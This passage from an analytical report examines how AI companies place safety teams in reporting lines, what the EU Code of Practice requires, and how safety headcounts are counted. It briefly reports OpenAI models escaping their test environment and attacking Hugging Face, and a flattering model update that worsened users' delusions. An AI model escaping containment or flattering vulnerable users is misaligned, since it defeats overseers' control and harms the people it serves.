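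OpenAI's refusal-policy writers and evaluators, including the Preparedness staff, still have an oversight role, but they now report to the executive who leads the teams that build the models. Google's Responsible Innovation reviewers kept their oversight role in Trust and Safety, outside the chain of command for Gemini. The 90 people due to move to global affairs would also keep their oversight role, but they would be further from the model builders than before.

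The remaining teams fit less well. OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams dealt more with the company's policy and purpose than with the risks of particular products. Anthropic's Societal Impacts researchers help the builders, as overseers do, and can also take findings to the trust that elects most of the board, a little like auditors. But they study Claude's effects on people, whereas an auditor would check whether Anthropic follows its own rules.

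None of the eleven moves involved auditors, and most AI developers seem to have few of them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that outside checks on these companies mostly cover narrow technical claims, and that there is little evidence that anyone examines how the whole company manages risk. Microsoft is a partial exception because its policy for its most advanced models is subject to independent internal audit.

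Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely consider themselves responsible for managing risk, and thinks companies should arguably not make them overseers. He would give that job to risk-management and legal teams. On his view, a company that moves a behavior or ethics team loses less independence than critics fear, provided that someone else oversees risk. At OpenAI the obvious candidate is the Safety Advisory Group, though many of its members probably work under Chen.

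In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed the model, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns auditors alone and comes from a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at German multinationals. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. Critics also say that several layers of responsibility let everyone assume somebody else is checking. The model is useful for seeing who reports to whom, but not for determining whether a particular company is safer.

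### What the EU code requires

European regulators have turned much the same scheme into a written standard. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models and is part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may comply in other ways and the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026. That date was about three weeks after the news that OpenAI had put its safety teams under Glaese.

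Under the code, a company must define who is responsible for what. It meets this requirement if it assigns four responsibilities. A board committee or similar body oversees risk management. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who "must not also be responsible" for research or product development, monitors how the company manages those risks. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the arrangements are adequate.

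The code therefore allows integration. A head of research is supposed to own the risks of a new model, and will do that better with safety specialists on staff. But a company that wants to rely on the code's four-part test can't also make the head of research the monitor.

OpenAI's board committee fits the oversight role, and Chen fits the role of owner. Neither Chen nor Glaese could be the monitor, because both run research. Jain could be the monitor only if she belonged to OpenAI's top management and ran no research, and even then she would be monitoring her boss's boss. OpenAI would do better with a monitor from outside the research organization.

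Microsoft's arrangement looks closer to meeting the test. In 2023 its chief responsible AI officer reported to the company's president, who did not build models. At Google, Anca Dragan's joint leadership of Gemini's post-training would rule her out as monitor. An executive in global affairs might qualify, since that division does not build models.

But the code also covers resources, and Google's plan looks weaker there, because a monitor in global affairs could be independent and still lack the information to do the job. Companies must give people with responsibility for risk enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Evaluators should get the training data they need and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model can do. They should also get enough time, which the code puts at 20 business days or more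 for most risks and methods. At OpenAI, testing had reportedly shrunk to days by 2025.

The code is vaguer about how companies must promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs of one include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for staff who assess risks, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company could satisfy most of this with evaluators inside research if it kept the release schedule from affecting their pay and careers, though few outsiders could tell whether it had.

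Staff who work on tone and distress get less from the code, because it covers only "systemic" risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to meet the code, covers all four. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand. Flattery that worsens one person's delusions is not an influence campaign, so it would probably fall outside all four.

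However, when companies look for further risks, they are supposed to draw on a list of examples that includes public mental health. A company that took this example seriously could treat emotional dependence as a systemic risk, which would give its distress specialists a claim to the same time, access and independent monitor as its biosecurity testers.

### What evidence could show an effect

Release delays are the most visible sign that safety staff have influence, but they are ambiguous. If OpenAI delays a model for a month, its evaluators may have won an argument they would have lost a year earlier, or the model may have a worse fault than the last one. The August slowdown could be either. The Next Web suggests a better test: whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. By October The News International was describing OpenAI as pausing training. But without knowing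 who asked for a pause and why, nobody can attribute it to the reporting line.

Published evaluations could show a trend if a company ran the same test on every release, but companies often change their tests, with good reason, as the old ones become too easy. Any effect of a move would also take time to appear, because a model released soon afterward, as GPT-5 was, reflects the old arrangement.

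Incidents matter most, but they are so rare that a change in their yearly count can mislead. Suppose a company averages two serious failures a year and has only one in the year after it moves its safety staff. If failures happen independently and the move changed nothing, the company would still have one or none in about 41% of years, and none in about 14%.

Incident counts also miss whatever nobody notices. The Next Web reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had been escaping their test environment for months before anyone caught them, so the episode may have begun under one reporting line and been discovered under another. If safety staff who work alongside the trainers notice more failures, a successful move could raise the count.

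Comparing companies is no easier, because the eleven cases involve five companies and many kinds of work. Five of the cases took place at OpenAI within 21 months, so the effects of one move overlap with those of the next. Companies also tend to reorganize when something else is changing. Microsoft was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products, and OpenAI was speeding up its releases. Harm might therefore rise after a move because of the hurry, or fall because the models improved.

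A company could learn more about the effects of a move from events that are more frequent than serious incidents and more directly affected by who reports to whom. It could record how many business days evaluators had before each release, and how often the trainers altered a planned change after behavior staff objected. These numbers might shift within months of a move, long before a change in serious incidents became visible.

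Some of this information should already exist. Companies that follow the EU code must send regulators a report on each new model that describes how they decided to release it and what access and resources their internal evaluators had. The reports also cover the principles the model should follow and the topics it should refuse, which is the work of the behavior and policy teams. The public may get only a summary. By comparing reports from before and after a move, regulators could at least see whether evaluators had more time and whether the same people still made the release decision. This comparison could work for OpenAI's 2026 moves, but the Model Behavior merger is probably too early, because it happened in the month the EU rules took effect.

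## How safety headcounts treat staff who moved

When an AI company reorganizes its safety staff, journalists and critics often ask how many people still work on safety. The companies rarely give a number, so the published figures come from a witness in court, a newspaper columnist, a former employee and outside estimates. For OpenAI, the figures range from 15 people to about 200, mostly because the sources differ on which jobs count as safety work.

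### Where the published numbers come from

The largest figure for OpenAI, about 200 people working on safety, comes from Zico Kolter, the outside professor who chairs its board's Safety and Security Committee. He gave it in May 2026 while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an item from a live blog of the trial, lists the groups he described. The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations, the preparedness team on OpenAI's framework for severe risks, and the alignment team on training models to fit human values. He also named investigations teams and the model policy team, which he said develops the Model Spec.

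Kolter's list therefore includes the people who write refusal policies. His 200 may or may not include the behavior researchers in Post-Training. Much of their work is training models to fit human values, but OpenAI keeps them in a different group from the alignment team. It is also unclear whether he counts former staff of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, the teams OpenAI broke up in 2024. Kolter told the court that other teams now do some of the research those two did. By his account, someone who moved from AGI Readiness to a product group and still studies concentrations of power there would be doing safety work, but his total might not include them.

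A director of a company accused of abandoning its mission has some reason to prefer a generous definition, but his figure matches an earlier one. In March 2026 Olson made what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading AI companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, reports about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 staff. It puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The agreement on 200 is weak confirmation, since both figures may come from the same OpenAI statement.

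Olson's counting method is not public, but subtraction gives a clue to it. If 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and three at xAI, about 170 were left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. DeepMind's responsibility team had about 90 people in August 2026, and its AGI safety team had 30 to 50 in 2024. Subtracting both teams leaves 30 to 50 for all of Anthropic, which seems too few for a company with separate teams for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and testing dangerous abilities. The dates don't match exactly, but Olson probably left out some group that another counter would have included. DeepMind's responsibility team, which also studies how people interact with chatbots, is a likely candidate.

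Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave a much smaller number for the company that August. He told Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight researchers who had recently left, in addition to the two leaders of Superalignment, so the named departures account for most of the drop. Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on keeping future, far more capable systems under control, so his count would have excluded Andrea Vallone's refusal-policy team. Goldman notes that other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of current models.

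Kokotajlo's figure of 16 also depends on whether he counted people who had changed teams. He said that some Superalignment staff had moved to groups where they could continue similar projects. If he left them out, more than 16 people were still doing the work, and part of the "exodus" was staff changing teams. Goldman's article doesn't make clear whether he counted them, and Kokotajlo was relying partly on friends inside the company.

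Outside estimates that include only teams working full time on technical safety research are just as low. One from 2025, based mostly on websites and published research agendas, gave 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, plus 10 at OpenAI working on governance. Its compiler acknowledged that the real totals could be much higher if they included staff who spend some of their time on safety. This method misses people such as a behavior researcher in Post-Training, whose team publishes no safety agenda.

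The increase in these figures for OpenAI's safety staff, from 16 in August 2024 to 200 in May 2026, mostly reflects a change in what they count. Some growth is likely, given how fast the company was hiring.

### What companies answer when someone asks

The Future of Life Institute has tried to collect comparable numbers directly from the companies. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025; copy completed by Anthropic) asks each one to name any team "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", describe its mission and give its approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers. Companies must count each person once, under their primary team.

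That instruction prevents double counting, but the result is not really a full-time equivalent. Someone who spends three days a week on a safety team and two on a product counts as one person, while someone who spends two days on safety and three on the product counts as zero. The restriction to researchers and engineers also excludes many of the people whose moves matter here. A former chemist who writes the rules on which synthesis questions a model may answer would not count, however much those rules affect the model.

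The form is ambiguous about whether behavior researchers count. Companies are supposed to distinguish forward-looking research from immediate product safety, and the form's first example of product safety is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the core work of post-training groups. Read literally, this would let a company count most of the people who turn a raw model into an assistant. But the team as a whole must focus primarily on safety research, and few post-training leaders would describe their group that way.

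In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Chinese developer Z.ai counted its post-training team along with its evaluation and safety teams, for a total of 20 to 30 technical staff. In the July 2026 edition, it listed only a Safety Center with "10+". Z.ai may have cut its safety staff, or it may have stopped counting post-training staff. Since "10+" has no upper limit, the number may not have fallen.

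Z.ai was nevertheless the only company to give any number in either edition. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size, and Google DeepMind answered other questions but not this one. The other four of the nine companies in the index, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

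In 2025, OpenAI named seven subteams and projects under Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, including interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and work to stop models from scheming. In 2026 it added Preparedness. Neither year's list mentions model policy or the behavior researchers, but OpenAI introduced both lists with the word "include", so it did not present them as complete. Kolter named model policy as a safety team in the same spring that OpenAI left it out of its survey answer. OpenAI probably left it out because the survey emphasized technical research.

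Elsewhere in the 2026 survey, OpenAI offered behavior work as evidence of its safety practices. Asked whether it could respond to an AI emergency, it cited its withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. It also described new launch tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, first published with GPT-5.3 Instant. Its older tests used a fixed conversation and graded the model's reply. In the new ones, a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so the conversation can vary.

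For example, a simulated user might complain about a bad week, receive warm sympathy, and start writing that nobody else understands her. A fixed script cannot show whether the model encouraged that, because the user's next line is the same whatever the model writes. OpenAI adopted the new method partly because its models had already reached the top scores on the older tests. It did not identify in its survey answer which team built the tests. If the behavior researchers helped build them, OpenAI claimed their work as safety work without listing them among its safety teams.

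Anthropic gave essentially the same answer in both years, naming alignment science, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team and safeguards, "and more". Between the two editions, it moved the Frontier Red Team into the Anthropic Institute alongside Societal Impacts. The red team stayed on the list. Societal Impacts was not named in either year, though "and more" could include it.

Companies have reasons to keep their answers vague. The institute invites them to "showcase" their practices, lets them skip any question and publishes every response, so a company that names eight teams looks better than one that says its eight teams have 60 people. A missing figure is weak evidence of small teams. A company with large teams would have more to gain from giving a figure, but Anthropic gave none either, and it got the highest grade in the index.

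### Four counting rules

Someone counting safety staff can classify people by their team's name, the managers above them, how they spend their time, or what their work produces. The table applies each of these four rules to three people after the moves described in earlier sections: a behavior researcher in OpenAI's Post-Training group, a refusal-policy writer under OpenAI's research chief, and a societal-impact researcher in the Anthropic Institute.

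| Rule | Behavior researcher | Refusal-policy writer | Societal-impact researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team name | No | Yes, through Safety Systems | No |
| Reporting line, strictly applied | No | No since March 2026 | Yes |
| Share of time | Partly | Almost entirely | Partly |
| What the work produces | Yes for a test of flattery, no for a wittier tone | Yes | Yes if a finding leads to a safeguard |

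Counting by team name is the easiest method, and most outsiders use some version of it because names are often the only information they have. The 2025 merger did not change the count, because neither Model Behavior nor Post-Training had "safety" in its name. Anthropic's character researchers count as safety staff under this method because they belong to the Alignment team.

This makes the rule easy to game, since a company can raise its safety headcount by renaming a group. If it renamed a 150-person post-training group "Safe Post-Training", a count based on group names would rise by 150 even though nobody's work had changed. Real names can combine safety and post-training, probably with good reason in the case of Google DeepMind, which has advertised for a scientist in "Gemini Safety Post-Training".

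Names and titles also mislead honest observers. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on July 24. That was Joshua Achiam's last day, so the "safety chief" in the headline was probably Achiam, the company's chief futurist. The label fit his years of safety research, but a headcount based on job titles that month would not have included him.

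A reporting-line rule is based on the argument that safety staff should be able to object without permission from the people they are checking. In its strict form, the rule counts a person only if no manager between them and the chief executive is responsible for building models or selling products. The rule doesn't apply this test to the chief executive, who is always responsible for both, because otherwise every company's count would be zero.

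Under this rule, OpenAI's refusal-policy writers, evaluators and alignment researchers all stopped counting as safety staff in March 2026, when the safety teams moved under Mark Chen. Kolter testified about two months later. So the same people in the same jobs could count as 200 safety staff under one rule and none under the other.

The rule measures independence, so its zero for OpenAI does not show that safety work there had ended. It gives odd results as a measure of how much safety work gets done. The roughly 90 people whom Google planned to move out of DeepMind would start to count once they joined global affairs, even though some of them expected to know less about Gemini there. Any researcher at the Anthropic Institute counts, even one who spends the whole year studying which jobs people use Claude for.

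Under a milder version of the rule, people count as safety staff if the head of their own unit is responsible for safety. All 200 people on Kolter's list would probably pass, since Saachi Jain heads safety systems and Glaese is vice president of research and safety. But a company could then satisfy the rule by changing an executive's title. If Max Schwarzer had become "head of post-training and model safety" in August 2025, the Model Behavior researchers would have joined a safety unit.

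Counting in full-time equivalents avoids the problem of labels. The total adds up the share of working time that each person spends on safety:

FTE = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ,

where s is one person's share, between 0 and 1, and n is the number of people in the company. This rule suits staff who moved better than the others do, because a move changes the total only if it changes how people spend their days. A behavior researcher who used to spend half the week on flattery and now spends a quarter of it there goes from 0.5 to 0.25, a loss that no list of teams would show.

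Estimating s is difficult because many tasks, such as building a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, cannot be split. The researcher who designed that reward could honestly put s at 0%, 50% or 100%. Managers will tend to report a higher figure to the board and a lower one when they have to justify the team's value to the product.

Small shares of time also add up quickly across a big company. If 4,000 employees who don't work on safety each claim 1% of their time for it, about 24 minutes in a 40-hour week, they contribute 40 full-time equivalents, nearly three times the size of the old Model Behavior team. An annual training course and a few checklists could take up that 1%. OpenAI has said that ethics has no single owner, and it could easily count ethics work this way and get a large number even if nobody had ethics as their job. Setting a minimum would help, such as counting only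 people who spend at least 20% of their time on the work.

Under the last rule, a person counts as safety staff if their work makes a model less likely to cause harm, regardless of their label or schedule. A refusal-policy writer clearly counts, because trainers, evaluators and monitoring staff all use the writer's definitions. The behavior researcher counts for work on a grader that marks down unearned praise, but not for work on one that rewards better jokes. The societal-impact researcher counts for the study that found a network of spam bots and led Anthropic to change its monitoring.

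Outsiders can seldom see such products, so they tend to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies' volume of safety publications with their reputations in the AI safety community, where Anthropic usually comes first and DeepMind and OpenAI next. The cross-posted version opens with a warning that it accurately measures something with a dubious connection to what matters.

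That warning applies especially to staff who moved. Societal-impact researchers would rank high in a count based on publications, because publishing is a central part of their job. Refusal-policy writers would hardly appear in it, because companies mostly keep their documents private. A precise boundary between permitted and forbidden chemistry, for example, is useful to anyone trying to get around it. A behavior researcher who moves from a small research team to a large training group may publish less but have more effect on the model.

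Companies could raise such a count by publishing more short papers or by describing general improvements as safety research. A model that follows instructions better usually also follows safety rules better, so companies can often claim a safety benefit for a capability paper. *Safetywashing* described this problem.

### A worked example for OpenAI

OpenAI's figures show how much the choice of counting rule matters. The example is only illustrative because it combines numbers from different dates: Kolter's figure of 200 safety staff from May 2026, 14 behavior researchers from August 2025, and a round figure of 4,500 total employees in spring 2026. It also assumes that all 14 behavior researchers are still at OpenAI and that the 200 did not include them.

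| Who counts | People | Share of 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| The groups Kolter listed | 200 | 4.4% |
| Those groups and all 14 behavior researchers | 214 | 4.8% |
| Those groups and half of the behavior researchers' time | 207 | 4.6% |
| Only staff outside the research chief's organization | 0 | 0% |

If Kolter had already counted the behavior researchers, adding them would count them twice, and the total without them would be 186, or 4.1%. In any of these cases, they change OpenAI's share by less than half a percentage point. Critics worry that the 2025 merger erased safety staff, and defenders reply that the staff are all still there, but the rounding in most published estimates would hide the difference.

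The 14 staff who moved matter far more in a count of people working on a narrower problem. Suppose 20 people at OpenAI spend most of their time on how its models treat lonely, distressed or easily flattered users, and 10 of them are former Model Behavior researchers. A count that leaves out Post-Training would miss half of this group, although the company's total safety headcount would barely change. Someone investigating flattery would learn more from the number of people working on it than from a share for all safety work.

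The safety share also depends on how many people the company employs in total. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, nearly double its staff that spring. If it reached 8,000 and kept 200 safety staff, the share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5% without anyone leaving or moving. Keeping the share steady would take about 356 safety staff. But many of the new employees would presumably sell and support products, and it isn't obvious that safety staff should grow in proportion to the sales force. A share of research and engineering staff would be more informative, but OpenAI would have to publish that number as well.

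Moving staff between divisions can change both the number of safety staff and the total headcount used to calculate their share. Olson compared Google DeepMind, a division, with three whole companies. If her count of 373 safety staff had included all 90 of the responsibility staff whom Google planned to move to global affairs, the transfer would have cut the count to 283 and the four-company share from 3.4% to 2.6%, without changing who worked at Google.

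A head count also gives every departure equal weight. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 were 1.5% of a safety staff of about 200, too few to change an approximate count. But they said that safety workers would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. If they are right, the dismissals reduced what the remaining staff are willing to tell their managers, which a head count doesn't measure.

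### What outsiders would need to see

A company that wanted outsiders to check its numbers could start by publishing a list of teams, with a one-sentence description of each team's task, its size and the managers above it. Readers could then apply either of the first two rules, counting teams by name or leaving out every team that reports to a research or product executive. Most of what the public knows about reporting lines at OpenAI has come from memos that reached journalists, so outsiders can currently apply the second rule only to reorganizations that someone leaked.

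That list would be more useful if it showed reporting lines in a separate column instead of using them to decide who counts as safety staff. A reader could then see that a company has 200 safety staff and that all of them work under the head of research. Both facts matter, and a total of either 200 or zero would leave one of them out.

Applying the time rule requires the number of people who work on safety full time and part time, and a definition of part time. Microsoft comes closest, but it has not said how much of the week its part-time responsible-AI staff spend on that work. A company could reduce the uncertainty by asking a random sample of staff what they did in the past month. For people in a merged team, it would be useful to compare their answers from the month before the move with their answers a year after it.

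To apply the rule based on what the work produces, a company would have to describe a few products and who made them. OpenAI already publishes the results of its emotional reliance tests with each major model. If it added, for example, that four people from Post-Training and six from Safety Systems built those tests, readers would know that behavior researchers still did safety work after the merger. System cards would be a natural place for this, because their readers already want to know what the company tested.

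Year-to-year comparisons need one more thing, a statement of why the total changed. Accountants use this kind of table to explain the difference between a company's cash at the start and end of a year. Here is an invented example for safety staff:

| Change over the year | People |
|---|---|
| Safety staff in January | 200 |
| New hires | +30 |
| Left the company | −20 |
| Moved to a training or product group | −14 |
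| Existing staff whose teams now count as safety | +40 |
| Safety staff in December | 236 |

The company could announce that its safety staff had grown by 18%. Without the 40 people it reclassified, the total would have fallen by four. If the 14 who moved still did the same work, the number of people doing safety work would have risen by 10, the difference between hires and departures. All three descriptions are accurate, and a reader needs the table to choose between them. In a real case, Microsoft's reported growth included some existing employees as well as new hires.

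Companies may object that such lists would help competitors recruit their staff. This is a real risk for teams with only a handful of specialists, and several of OpenAI's senior safety people have left for Anthropic. But recruiters in such a small field already know who the specialists are, mostly from their papers and social media profiles. A company that was still worried could publish ranges, as Z.ai did in 2025. A range of 20 to 30 people could hide a few departures, but not the loss of 14 people to another group, which would put any team in that range below 20 in the next report.
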